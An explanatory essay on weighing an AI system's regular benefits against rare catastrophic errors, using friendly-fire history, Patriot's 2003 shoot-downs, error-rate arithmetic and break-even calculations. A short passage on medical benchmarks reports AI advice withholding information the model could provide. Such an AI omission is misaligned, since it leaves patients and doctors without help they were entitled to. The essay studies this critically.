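# Deciding whether to deploy an AI system whose rare errors are catastrophic

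## What has to be decided, and the terms used

An AI system can do useful work nearly every time it runs and still, on rare occasions, make a mistake that kills people. Whoever decides whether to deploy such a system has to weigh its regular benefits against a rare but very large harm. Engineers, doctors and military planners have long faced the same problem with alarms, screening tests and automatic weapons, and many of the usable figures come from their work. A severe error is a mistake whose harm is very large compared with the value of one correct use. For example, an air-defence battery makes a severe error when it fires on its own side's aircraft.

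Average accuracy is a poor guide to this decision because it doesn't show how many errors are severe. A system that is right 99.9% of the time makes 1,000 errors in a million uses. Suppose, with invented values, that each correct use is worth $1 and each ordinary error costs $10 to fix. If all the errors are ordinary, users gain $999,000 and lose $10,000, which leaves them $989,000 ahead. If just one of the errors is severe and costs $1 million, the accuracy is still 99.9%, but users lose about $11,000 overall. A system that is only 99% accurate, but whose 10,000 errors are all ordinary, would leave them $890,000 ahead.

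### Four outcomes

A system that decides whether to act can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. For example, an air-defence system decides whether to fire at a contact, meaning an aircraft or missile that its radar has detected.

| | The system fires | The system holds fire |
|---|---|---|
| **The contact is hostile** | Correct action: the threat is gone | Miss: the threat gets through |
| **The contact is friendly, neutral or civilian** | False alarm: the system attacks its own side or a bystander | Correct restraint: the aircraft flies on |

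The two mistakes are seldom equally harmful, and their relative harm can change even when the equipment does not. *Who Goes There* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress after the Persian Gulf War, compares fighters that guard an aircraft carrier with fighters that guard a wide stretch of territory. Shooting down a friend is equally bad in both settings, but missing an enemy is worse near a carrier. A single attacker that reaches a carrier may disable it for a long time, whereas an intruder that gets past the outer layer of a territorial defence still has to get past the next one. So the Navy's wartime rule was to presume that an aircraft approaching the carrier was hostile unless it could prove otherwise, and the rule for area defence was to presume that an unknown aircraft might be a friend. Tank crews tended towards the Navy's presumption, because the tank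 that shoots first has a large advantage and the crew's own lives are at risk.

In medicine, an AI system that advises doctors can do severe harm by recommending a dangerous drug or by leaving out the test that would have found a cancer. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu et al., 2025), a benchmark of AI advice on medical consultations, counts harm from both omissions and bad recommendations, and includes a "do nothing" option to measure the harm from inaction. According to the summary of its results in *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which covers 20 language models and four clinical AI tools, the advice carried potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. These figures are based on physicians' judgements of what the advice could have led to, not counts of injured patients. Even so, a developer who looked only for harmful recommendations would have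 overlooked most of these errors.

The choice of model can also depend on this. *IatroBench* (2026), another medical benchmark, scores harmful statements and harmful omissions separately, and the two scores rank the models differently. One possible explanation is that developers train models against a measure that penalises harmful statements but mostly leaves out unhelpful omissions. *IatroBench* did not test that explanation directly, and it found no support for a related prediction, that more intense safety training would go with a larger gap between the information a model can provide and what it does provide.

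### The numbers a decision needs

Exposure is the number of occasions on which the severe error could happen. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed how Patriot, an American surface-to-air missile system, performed in the 2003 Iraq war. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights in 30 days, over or near some 60 Patriot fire units, so there were millions of occasions on which a unit could have observed a friendly aircraft. At that exposure, planners should expect a failure that has a one-in-a-million chance per observation. An error rate means little unless they specify whether it is per flight or per observation, because the exposure is 41,000 if they count flights and millions if they count observations.

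The base rate is the share of cases that are of the kind the system looks for. Patriot's job in that war was to stop ballistic missiles, and it engaged nine. The Defense Science Board puts the ratio at roughly one enemy for every 4,000 friends. If each of the 41,000 friendly flights and nine missiles counts as one contact, a Patriot force that never fired would have handled 41,000 of 41,009 contacts correctly, an accuracy of 99.98%, without stopping any missiles. A force that stopped all nine missiles but also fired on one in every thousand friendly aircraft would have attacked 41 friends and still had an accuracy of 99.9%.

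This is the reason for keeping two error rates instead of one. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless contacts on which the system acts, and the miss rate is the share of real threats that it lets through. Write *N* for exposure, *b* for the base rate, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *m* for the miss rate. Then:

- expected false alarms = *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f*
- expected misses = *N* × *b* × *m*

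When threats are rare, (1 − *b*) is close to 1, and even a tiny *f* yields many false alarms. A designer can usually lower one of the two rates by moving the threshold, the score above which the system acts, but this raises the other rate.

*N* and *b* depend on where and when people use the system, so testing the system alone cannot measure them. The same software can be acceptable in one place and dangerous in another. In 2003, Patriot ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design, but found it poorly suited to conditions in which almost everything in the sky was friendly.

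Each outcome also needs a value that reflects how good or bad it is. Money is convenient for examples, but real values must also account for lives, equipment and the behaviour of the people who remain. The Office of Technology Assessment records from Army experience that after a friendly-fire incident, units may hesitate to call on supporting weapons, lose confidence in their leaders and become less aggressive. The value assigned to a false alarm should include these effects, although they are much harder to count than lost aircraft.

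The last entry is what would happen without the system. Operational value is the good a system does in use, measured against that alternative. In the dollar example, the alternative was that nothing happens, and one severe error was enough to outweigh the system's benefits. Suppose instead that human staff already do the work equally well, except that they make two severe errors in every million cases. A system that makes one would then save about $1 million. For Patriot, the alternative was nine missiles arriving unopposed, and the number of people they would have killed has to be estimated.

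### Combat identification and IFF

Combat identification means telling friend, enemy and neutral apart before firing. The Office of Technology Assessment describes it as combining a general picture of the battle, such as where each side's units should be, with specific evidence about the contact in view. Rules of engagement are the standing instructions on when to shoot, including what the shooter should presume when the evidence is inconclusive.

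IFF, short for identification friend or foe, supplies part of the specific evidence. When the radar finds a contact, an interrogator pointed in the same direction sends a coded radio query. If the aircraft carries a working transponder (a radio that answers automatically), the transponder checks the code and, if it is valid, sends a coded reply. The interrogator matches that reply to the direction of the radar beam, and the operator's screen marks the contact as a friend. In Mode 4, the encrypted form in service in 2003, the query has four timing pulses followed by up to 32 coded ones. The reply is three pulses, sent after one of 16 possible delays, as the study's chapter *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* describes. Encryption guards against an enemy sending a valid query to make friendly aircraft reveal where they are, or sending a valid reply to pass for a friend.

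A valid reply is good evidence that the contact is a friend, but a missing reply leaves it unidentified. It may be an enemy, a neutral aircraft, or a friend whose transponder is broken or switched off, or whose signals the enemy is jamming. Several experienced pilots told the study's staff that in the Vietnam War they switched their transponders off as soon as they entered enemy airspace, for fear that a query would give them away.

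How strongly a missing IFF reply suggests an enemy depends on the base rate. Suppose that IFF had failed on 1% of the 41,000 flights over Iraq. That figure is invented, though the Defense Science Board did find that Mode 4 "performed very poorly". Then 410 friendly flights would have failed to reply, along with nine missiles, and a shooter who knew nothing else about a silent contact should have put the chance that it was a friend at about 98%. In March 2003 a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Register (2004) reported that the British government linked the loss to a failure of the aircraft's IFF and described the American troops as inexperienced, reliant on technology, and short of equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft.

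Proof that a contact is hostile has to come from something other than IFF. Long-range radar may have tracked it taking off from an enemy airfield, or its radio and radar transmissions may identify it. The spinning blades of a jet engine also leave a faint pattern in a radar echo, but the pattern identifies only the engine. The *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* chapter points out that the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport use the same type. In September 2016 the Army began operational tests of a Patriot upgrade. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, the upgrade was meant to improve combat identification, including a newer form of IFF called Mode 5. Better equipment makes friendly aircraft less likely to fail to reply, but a missing reply still doesn't prove that a contact is hostile.

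### Friendly fire as a model case

Friendly fire, also called fratricide in the military literature, means casualties from one's own or allied weapons, fired in the belief that the target was the enemy. It is a useful example here because people can die both when a crew fires on its own side and when it fails to fire on the enemy. In many civilian uses, a cautious operator can switch the system off and lose only convenience, but an air-defence crew that never fires will lose people to the enemy. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that overly strict rules against friendly fire could cause more deaths than they prevent.

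These cases are also attractive because they are well documented. A lost aircraft is hard to overlook, and investigators can usually establish whose weapon hit it. After the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet in December 2024, the Navy published its investigation. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the investigation traced the error in part to rushed training and failed equipment. When Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters in March 2026, US Central Command acknowledged it within a day, in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. *US military says F-16 went down in the Mideast* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that an American F-16 went down on 4 December 2026 after what the military called "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft. The Pentagon now uses that phrase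 in place of "friendly fire", so anyone who searches its future records will need both terms.

Modern AI differs from the Patriot of 2003 in ways that limit which lessons carry over. The Patriot was conventional automation with a human crew, used for one narrow decision, whether to fire. A language model answers open-ended requests from strangers, and its severe errors may take forms that nobody listed beforehand. Its harms are also easier to miss, since a patient who follows bad advice may never learn that it was bad. Records of AI harm are much thinner as well. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection, has indexed more than 1,200 cases of harm or near-harm since 2020, but it relies on journalists' reports. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) cautions that the database overrepresents attention-grabbing cases and that its mix of incidents may not match how common each kind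 is. A list of incidents also doesn't provide the exposure, the number of uses in which nothing went wrong. The friendly-fire cases can therefore illustrate how to make the decision, but the error rates for an AI system have to come from that system and its own setting.

The decision-maker first defines the severe error and counts how often it occurs, then weighs the expected harm against operational value and sets the threshold for acting. The next step is to check whether a human supervisor catches the error, whether testing can show that it is rare enough, and whether the worst case is so bad that it should override the average. The decision-maker then decides how to restrict the system, introduce it in stages and, if necessary, withdraw it.

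## Defining the severe error and counting how often it occurs

Calculating an error rate requires deciding which events count as errors, which occasions go into the denominator, and how to find errors that nobody reports. These decisions have changed estimates of friendly fire's share of casualties. American military writers long put it at about 2%, but doctors who investigated casualties one by one found between 10% and 24%.

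### What counts as friendly fire

The Office of Technology Assessment describes older, broader definitions under which an artillery shell that falls short and lands on friendly troops is friendly fire, while one that bursts in the gun and kills the gunner is an accident. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command adopted a stricter definition of friendly fire, which requires that someone used a weapon intending to kill the enemy or destroy the enemy's equipment. On a strict reading of that definition, a missile that goes astray because of a fault is also an accident.

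The share of American combat deaths in the Gulf War caused by friendly fire depends on what counts as friendly fire. The usual figure is 35 of 148 deaths, or 24%. Seven of the 35 were Marines who died when an air-launched missile malfunctioned in flight and hit their vehicle, and one was a soldier who died when an artillery round burst too early. If those eight deaths are not counted as friendly fire, the share falls to 18%. The Pentagon's list of incidents also includes three damaged tanks that American crews destroyed on purpose to keep the enemy from capturing them.

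The Army's rule covers only harm to friendly forces. In 1968, a faulty bomb rack caused an American F-4 in Vietnam to drop napalm on a church, killing 13 civilians. A friendly-fire count under that rule would leave out those deaths because the victims were civilians and the cause was mechanical, but anyone deciding whether to keep using the equipment would want to include them.

### Where the 2% figure came from

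*Friendly Fire* (Sa'adah, 1992), a paper by an Army doctor, traces the figure to French hospitals in 1915. A survey of patients' artillery wounds found that French guns had caused 2.2% of them. After the war General Alexandre Percin, a former inspector of French artillery training, applied that rate to all French casualties from artillery and estimated that French guns had caused about 75,000 of them. He wrote that the rate was "certainly far below reality", but an American infantry textbook repeated the 75,000 without that warning.

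*Amicicide* (Shrader, 1982), an Army survey of friendly-fire incidents, gave the American estimate of friendly fire's share of casualties, "perhaps less than 2 percent". Shrader drew on four figures. Percin's 75,000 was 1.5% of all French casualties, and friendly fire had wounded two of the first hundred Americans wounded in Korea. In Korean War records, 1.6% of casualties were listed under "accidents in the use of own weapons", and in Vietnam records, 2.85% of hostile deaths were listed under "misadventure". Shrader warned that he didn't know what the Korean category contained, and called the data "slim and slippery". He later told a reporter that his figure "wasn't by any means scientifically derived", but by then other writers had adopted it.

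The four clues roughly agree, which makes the 2% figure look better supported than it was. The two official categories came from casualty forms that had no proper way to record friendly fire, so both could be too low for the same reason. The figure's origin is also in some doubt. The Dupuy Institute's *A Friendly Fire Discussion* tentatively traces it to a Second World War study, and its author, a military historian, knows of no definitive study since.

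### What the detailed surveys found

Captain James Hopkins, a battalion surgeon in the Pacific in the Second World War, wanted to know whether body armour would save lives. All of his units' dead and wounded passed through his aid station. He recorded how each casualty happened and later interviewed survivors in rest camps. He attributed 18% of the 370 casualties to American weapons in American hands. Sa'adah applied the Army's stricter rule to the published case notes, removing cleaning accidents and a soldier whose gun went off when the trigger caught on a twig. The share fell to 14%, still seven times the usual figure.

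A larger team studied casualties on the Pacific island of Bougainville in 1944 and autopsied some of the dead. Another team collected cases in Vietnam from 1967 to 1969. The table gives Sa'adah's figures for these surveys and for the Gulf War.

| Survey | Casualties examined | Friendly-fire share, original definition | Share under the Army's stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 370 | 18% | 14% |
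| Bougainville, 1944 | 1,788 | 12% | 12% |
| Bougainville autopsies, 1944 | 99 deaths | 30% | 24% |
| Vietnam, 1967–69 | 5,993 | almost certainly over 10% | 11% |
| Vietnam autopsies, 1967–68 | 500 deaths | not reported | 10% |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 613 | 17% | not calculated |

The Vietnam percentages are rougher than the others. They include only casualties from four weapons that the enemy was unlikely to have: the M16 rifle, the M79 grenade launcher, the Claymore mine and artillery. They leave out every casualty from American hand grenades and mortars, so the true share may be higher. But Steinweg points out in *Piercing the Fog of War Surrounding Fratricide* that the Viet Cong did capture some M16s, so enemy fire may have caused some of the casualties counted. In one small set of autopsies, 11 soldiers had died from M16 bullets. The records attribute four of those deaths to friendly fire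 and one to an enemy sniper, and leave the other six unexplained.

Steinweg found similar shares in smaller sets of records: about 10% in the 1916 expedition into Mexico, eight of 82 casualties at one American aid station in the First World War, and three of 23 deaths in Panama in 1989. A Canadian study of metal fragments from wounds, which The Dupuy Institute cites, attributed 7% to 21% of Allied casualties in one 1945 operation to friendly artillery alone. None of these samples was drawn at random from a whole war, so they don't establish 10% to 24% as the general rate of friendly fire. But the shares are all well above 2%, and they come from people who looked at individual cases.

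Sa'adah also says that a reliable count should cover a clearly defined group, such as every casualty in one battle, and that investigators should examine every case in that group. They should ask the same questions each time, so that "friendly" and "hostile" are equally acceptable answers. The Gulf War count fell short because investigators seem to have examined mainly cases that already looked suspicious, and relied on reports from commanders who might face punishment. Sa'adah therefore treats its 35 deaths as a minimum.

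### How better evidence raises the count

After a night battle off Guadalcanal in 1942, the crew of the American cruiser *Atlanta* found that their ship had been hit by 19 shells containing green dye. American ships put dye in their shells so that gunners firing at the same target could tell their splashes apart, and green was the color used by another American cruiser, the *San Francisco*. Without the dye, the crew could easily have blamed the Japanese. The Office of Technology Assessment compares this with the depleted-uranium shells that American tanks fired in the Gulf War. Only American tanks had these shells, which left traces of uranium on whatever they hit, so a quick test could show whether an American tank had fired the shot.

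In Korea the evidence was much worse. Chinese and North Korean troops carried many American weapons, so a bullet's type didn't show which side had fired it. The Army later put its casualty records on 119,000 punch cards, with room for 50 facts about each casualty. Steinweg found that the cards were no help in identifying friendly fire, because the people collecting the data hadn't asked the right questions.

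The number of errors on record is the true number multiplied by the share that investigators detect. Suppose that friendly fire causes 12% of casualties and that investigators using the usual reports identify one case in six. The official figure is then 2%. If a new test detects every case, the official figure rises to 12% even though the true rate has not changed. Similarly, if an AI system logs every decision and the mistakes of the staff it replaced mostly went unrecorded, the AI can look worse even if it makes fewer errors. A fair comparison requires an equally thorough search for the errors of both.

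### Choosing the denominator

Friendly fire is usually measured as a share of a side's own losses, so the figure also depends on how many people the enemy kills. In the Gulf War, friendly fire caused 35 American combat deaths and other causes accounted for 113, so the friendly-fire share was 24%. If there had been ten times as many deaths from other causes, the share would have been 3%. At the extreme, friendly fire caused all the casualties on Kiska, an island off Alaska that 35,000 American and Canadian troops invaded in August 1943. There were no Japanese on the island, but the troops fought in fog for a day, and 28 men died and 50 were wounded.

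For this reason the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that friendly fire in the Gulf War was not worse than in earlier wars by any absolute measure. On a single day in August 1944, one British division reported 40 attacks by friendly aircraft, more than American forces suffered in the whole Gulf War.

Some Army analysts preferred to compare friendly-fire deaths with enemy deaths. The 35 friendly-fire deaths equal less than 0.2% of the enemy deaths, which numbered at least 20,000. The argument for this measure is that an army fighting an equal opponent needs to know how its mistakes compare with the damage it does. One practical objection is that armies rarely know how many enemies they have killed. One Korean War study's estimates ranged from one to three enemy casualties for each friendly one. Steinweg adds that an Iraqi soldier whom the Air Force bombed 200 miles behind the front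 was never a target for American ground troops, so he shouldn't count in a measure of how well those troops chose their targets. Sa'adah rejects the measure altogether, arguing that nobody can ever complete the count.

According to Steinweg, friendly fire destroyed 77% of the combat vehicles that American forces lost in the war. It also accounted for 24% of American deaths and 15% of non-fatal casualties, and the number of friendly-fire deaths was under 0.2% of the number of enemy deaths. All four figures are correct, but none is the error rate needed for a deployment decision. Calculating that rate would require the number of times a crew had friendly forces in its sights and could have fired, which nobody counted.

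### Errors that did not start with misidentification

The Office of Technology Assessment reproduces an Army analysis of 58 friendly fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, all involving direct fire, in which the gunner aims at a target in view. Poor coordination was the main cause in 45% of them, mistaking a friend for an enemy in 26%, and inexperience in 19%. The cause of the other 10% was unknown. Typically, a unit had taken a wrong turn, or nobody had told its neighbours where it was.

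A developer who defined the severe error as "the software labels a friend as an enemy" might therefore test for only a minority of the ways the system could kill friends. Better identification might still prevent more than 26% of incidents, because most had several causes and removing any one of them might have been enough. In one computer simulation of land combat, giving troops either perfect identification equipment or perfect knowledge of where everyone was eliminated friendly fire. It is safer to define the severe error by its result, such as an attack on a friend, and to record the causes separately.

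### Patriot in 2003

In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal, but it was not assigned to engage aircraft. The Defense Science Board counted up to 40 American fire units and 22 from four other countries. They engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they protected. Other sensors confirmed eight of the interceptions, and the ninth probably succeeded too. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

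American Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. The system had classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory review of how the Army had handled Patriot's human operators. In the Tornado case, the operators had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire.

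Patriot's automation was conventional, and Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had already shown the system misclassifying objects it detected. Software upgrades didn't fully solve the problem, and crew training didn't incorporate the test results. Crews had few other ways to check a classification, because IFF worked badly and little information came from other air-defence systems. The Defense Science Board described a complex chain of failures in these incidents and often lacked the data to establish exact causes.

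The number of incidents depends on the definition. The Defense Science Board counted three, including one in which the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. Hawley counted only the two in which Patriot fired. Two is the right number for judging Patriot's decisions to fire, but three is better for judging whether Patriot and friendly aircraft can safely work in the same area.

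The two shoot-downs produce very different rates:

| Denominator | Size | Rate of wrongly shooting down an aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements by American Patriot units | 11 | 18% |
| Days of deployment, added up over all units | about 1,800 | about 1 in 900 |
| Coalition flights | 41,000 | about 5 in 100,000 |
| Possible radar observations of friendly aircraft | millions | perhaps 1 in a million |

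The second row assumes that about 60 units were in place for all 30 days. The last row is the least certain, because the Defense Science Board says only that the possible observations were "in the millions". If each of 60 units had seen each flight once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations, or 0.8 events per million. The rate per flight may be too low, since some flights may never have come near an American Patriot unit. Two events are too few to estimate any of these rates precisely.

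Each rate suits a different decision. A pilot needs the risk per flight, and a commander deciding how many units to keep switched on can use the rate per day. Engineers need the rate per observation, because their software has to get each observation right. The crew can use the 18%, which is the share of the targets Patriot units fired on that were friendly. The general who asked for the research behind Hawley's report considered that rate unacceptable. The Defense Science Board, looking at the nine missiles, called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, but neither judgement is enough to decide whether Patriot was worth its errors.

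### How a tiny error rate becomes a large share of wrong shots

The 18% and the 5 in 100,000 are consistent because there were so many more friends than enemies in the sky. Let *R* be the number of friendly contacts for each enemy one. As before, *f* is the false-alarm rate and *m* is the miss rate. For each enemy contact, the system fires on 1 − *m* enemies and *R* × *f* friends, on average. The share of its shots that are wrong is therefore:

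wrong share = (*R* × *f*) / (*R* × *f* + 1 − *m*)

In Iraq there were 41,000 friendly flights and nine missiles, so *R* was about 4,556, which the Defense Science Board rounds to 4,000. Patriot fired on two of the 41,000 flights, so *f* was about 0.00005. It engaged all nine missiles, so *m* was zero. *R* × *f* is 0.22, and dividing 0.22 by 1.22 gives 18%, the share of Patriot's engagements that were against friendly aircraft.

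With the same error rate and a different mix of traffic, the result changes completely:

| Friendly flights per enemy missile | Share of shots that hit a friend |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% |
| 100 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 5% |
| 4,556 (Iraq, 2003) | 18% |
| 20,500 | 50% |

A tester who presented the system with equal numbers of friends and enemies would see about one wrong shot in 20,000 and might well conclude that it was safe. Patriot would have needed a false-alarm rate of about one in 450,000 flights, 22 times lower than its actual rate, to bring the share of wrong shots down to 1% in the conditions of 2003.

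The same arithmetic applies to any AI system that looks for something rare, such as fraud or an impending attack. If it raises an alarm on 0.1% of innocent cases and one case in 10,000 is guilty, about ten of every eleven alarms will be false, even if it never misses a guilty case. The alarms may still be useful if checking them takes little effort and does no harm. But if the system acts on its alarms without a check, it will act wrongly every time an alarm is false.

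### The incidents of 2026

All seven airmen survived the two incidents of 2026, in which three F-15Es were lost over Kuwait and an F-16 was lost near the Strait of Hormuz. CENTCOM confirmed the Kuwaiti mistake, adding that Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones had been attacking at the time and that the cause was under investigation. In September the US Congressional Research Service also listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses, according to Valduga (2026) in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*.

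How it happened is less certain. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal story that a single Kuwaiti fighter shot down all three jets with three missiles. The Journal's sources were three people familiar with initial reports. TWZ thought the visible damage fitted this account but could not confirm it.

The official finding of "incorrect targeting" in the F-16 crash is still preliminary, and a full investigation is under way (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). An unnamed American official told the Associated Press that American forces had fired on the jet (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). It is unclear whether anything hit it directly (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went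 down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The official statements on the two incidents don't mention AI or give the number of flights or engagements needed to calculate a rate.

The Pentagon's new term also has a new definition, which Toropin quotes as "the engagement of U.S. or allied forces by friendly units". Read literally, it includes shots that miss, and it applies whether or not the shooter believed the target was an enemy. A count based on this definition would be broader than a count of casualties, and it could be more useful, because near misses are more common than deaths and so reveal a problem sooner. But anyone comparing future totals with past ones will have to check that they count the same things.

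Whether 2003 or 2026 was worse also depends on whether we count deaths or aircraft. Patriot's two shoot-downs in 2003 killed three people and destroyed two aircraft, while the two incidents of 2026 killed nobody and destroyed four aircraft.

### Errors that come in clusters

Three aircraft were lost at once in the Kuwait incident. If the report that a single fighter was responsible is right, the losses probably had a common cause, such as the pilot misidentifying the aircraft, and a calculation that treated them as three independent errors would be misleading.

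Suppose an air force loses an average of three aircraft a year to friendly fire. If the losses happen one at a time and independently, the chance of a year with no losses is about 5% and the chance of losing nine or more is 0.4%. If aircraft are always lost three at a time, in an average of one incident a year, those chances rise to 37% and 8%. The average is the same, but in the second case a year with no losses is much weaker evidence of safety, and a year with nine or more is about 20 times as likely.

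Two older cases show how such clusters start. In July 1943, 144 transport aircraft carried American paratroopers over the Allied beachhead in Sicily. One machine-gunner opened fire, and according to the Office of Technology Assessment, everyone else on the ground then joined in. They shot down 23 aircraft and damaged 37, and 141 men died. A year later in Normandy, a faulty bomb rack made the lead bomber of a group release its bombs too early. The other 15 crews had orders to drop when the leader did, and their bombs killed 25 American soldiers and wounded 131.

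In Sicily the gunners reacted to one another, and in Normandy the crews followed a common rule. AI systems could fail in both ways. Systems that respond to each other's actions can spread a mistake, and thousands of copies of one model share the same faults, so an unusual input that misleads one copy is likely to mislead the rest. For such systems, the number of separate incidents and the size of the largest are worth recording along with the total number of errors.

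### A checklist for any AI system

Suppose a hospital is considering an AI assistant that recommends drug doses. Before anyone quotes an error rate for it, the hospital and the developer should agree on written answers to these questions.

- What exactly is the severe error? "A bad dose" is too vague. "A dose more than three times the safe maximum, or no warning about a life-threatening interaction" is something that two reviewers can check independently, and it includes failures to act.
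- Whose harm counts? Include everyone the system could injure, such as an unborn child, even if that person isn't the one it is meant to serve.
- What happens in borderline cases? A nurse may have typed the wrong weight, or a doctor may have approved the dose. Count the error by its result and record the causes separately, so that nobody can define a failure away as someone else's mistake.
- What is the unit? If one wrong entry in a drug table leads to 50 overdoses, that is one incident, 50 errors and up to 50 injured patients. Record all three.
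- What is the denominator, and which decision is it for? A developer may need the rate per recommendation, a patient the rate per hospital stay, and a pharmacist the share of warnings that are wrong. Publish the raw counts so that others can work out the rate they need.
- How common are dangerous cases in this hospital? A test set with equal numbers of safe and dangerous prescriptions will make the warnings look far more reliable than they will be on the ward.
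- Who looks for errors, and where? Reviewers should examine every case or a random sample, because complaints alone give only a minimum. They should search the records of the existing process just as carefully, and report cases with an unknown cause as unknown.
- Which errors could happen together? List what the copies of the system have in common, such as the model, the drug database and the latest update.
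- What if the definition changes? Keep the case notes, so that someone can recalculate the old figures under the new definition.

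## Weighing benefits and harms against the alternative

Once the decision-maker has defined a severe error and estimated its rate, they need to set a limit on that rate. The limit depends on how much good the system does, how much harm one severe error causes, and how often people would make severe errors without the system.

### The break-even error rate

Let *v* be the value of one use of the system compared with the alternative, leaving severe errors aside. Let *C* be the average harm from one severe error, in the same units as *v*. The system makes severe errors at a rate of *p* per use, and whatever it would replace makes them at a rate of *q*. Then:

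average gain per use = *v* − (*p* − *q*) × *C*

This is positive only if:

*p* − *q* < *v* / *C*

The quantity *v*/*C* is the break-even error rate. A system is worth deploying only if the severe errors it adds are rarer than that.

In the earlier dollar example, a million uses bring in $989,000 after ordinary errors, so *v* is about $0.99. A severe error costs $1 million, so the break-even rate is about 0.99 severe errors per million uses. If nobody would make the error without the system, a rate of one per million is slightly too high. If human staff already do the work equally well but make two severe errors per million, *v* and the break-even rate are both zero. The system then passes because *p* − *q* is minus one per million.

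*v* can also be negative. A system that costs $0.50 more per use than the staff it replaces, and is otherwise no better, has to prevent more than one severe error in every two million uses to justify the extra cost.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a similar tally for language models. From the value of correctly completed requests, they subtract the cost of running the model, repeating failed attempts and having people review the answers. They also subtract the probability of each kind of failure multiplied by the damage it does. They use a difference because a ratio of value to cost favours systems that do very little very cheaply. In their example, each correct answer is worth $1. One system completes 20% of requests at $0.01 per request, and another completes 90% at $0.10. The first system has the higher ratio (20, against 9) but gains $0.19 per request, compared with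 $0.80 for the second.

The number of uses doesn't change the break-even rate, because it multiplies the benefits and the harms equally, but it does matter when there are fixed costs. If a system yields an average net benefit of $0.10 per use but costs $50,000 to install, it needs 500,000 uses to pay for itself.

The base rate *b* matters more, because it affects *v*. If an unopposed threat would do harm *B*, a system that stops such threats is worth *b* × (1 − *m*) × *B* per contact. When there are no threats, this value is zero, and every severe error the system adds is a pure loss. This happened on Kiska in 1943, where there was nobody to fight. Owskey (1996) writes in *Fratricide* that aerial reconnaissance had suggested the Japanese were gone, but the commander went ahead with the full invasion, if only as an exercise.

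### Safeguards can cost lives too

A commander who already has a weapon usually has to decide how tightly to restrict it, so the alternative is a looser or stricter rule. The Office of Technology Assessment illustrates this choice with a curve. As safeguards tighten, deaths from friendly fire fall, but deaths from enemy fire rise, because crews hesitate or let real targets go. Total losses fall at first, reach a minimum and then rise. The curve has no figures on it, so these are invented:

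| Safeguards | Deaths from friendly fire | Deaths from enemy fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Light | 12 | 32 | 44 |
| Moderate | 7 | 35 | 42 |
| Strict | 4 | 43 | 47 |
| Very strict | 2 | 56 | 58 |

Moving from moderate to strict safeguards prevents three friendly-fire deaths but allows the enemy to kill eight more people. The best rule in the table still leaves seven friendly-fire deaths. A commander ordered to minimize friendly fire would choose the last row, which has the most total deaths.

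The level of caution that minimises total casualties depends on the circumstances. In the Gulf War, many friendly-fire incidents happened at night, at ranges where the Iraqis couldn't shoot back. Crews in that position can safely take time to check a target again, and at least one civilian analyst suggested that slower attacks would have been safer. The Army replied that speed keeps overall casualties low and that troops can't switch between doctrines at will. The Office of Technology Assessment thought stricter rules were worth considering when American weapons were clearly superior, but it acknowledged that slower fighting might have let the Iraqi army escape encirclement. Better identification equipment reduces this trade-off because crews who can recognise a target from further away can fire sooner and make fewer mistakes.

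A naval battle off Cape Esperance in October 1942 shows how a safeguard can help the enemy. The American admiral feared that his ships were firing on each other. He was probably right, since American cruisers had very likely just hit one of their own destroyers. He ordered a ceasefire and told his ships to flash their recognition lights. Each light cruiser had been firing about 150 rounds a minute, and the firing stopped for four minutes. The lights also showed the Japanese where the ships were and that the ships were American. Until then the Japanese commander had held back because he, too, thought that his own side was firing on him.

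Infantry officers in Vietnam made this trade-off deliberately. Artillery that keeps firing close in front of attacking troops stops the defenders from shooting, but some of its shells hit the attackers. One experienced officer told Shrader that he and others would accept up to 5% casualties from their own artillery before moving its fire further away. They expected the enemy to inflict another 5%, and believed it would inflict 15% without the close support.

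For an attacking force of 200, that means ten casualties from friendly fire and ten from enemy fire with artillery, compared with 30 from enemy fire without it. The artillery prevents 20 casualties and causes ten. The break-even point is 10% casualties from friendly artillery, twice the officers' limit. Friendly fire would cause half of the casualties with artillery and none without it, so a commander who tried to minimise friendly fire's share would forgo the artillery and have ten more casualties.

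This result depends on treating all casualties as equally bad. If a friendly-fire casualty counts *w* times as much as one from enemy fire, the close artillery is better only if 5*w* + 5 is less than 15, so *w* must be less than two. The percentages are also unmeasured rules of thumb. In the First World War, French officers reportedly held that infantry who lost fewer than 10% to their own artillery weren't following the shells closely enough. With the Vietnam figures, a 10% loss would cancel the benefit, although the machine guns of 1914–18 may have made the alternative far worse.

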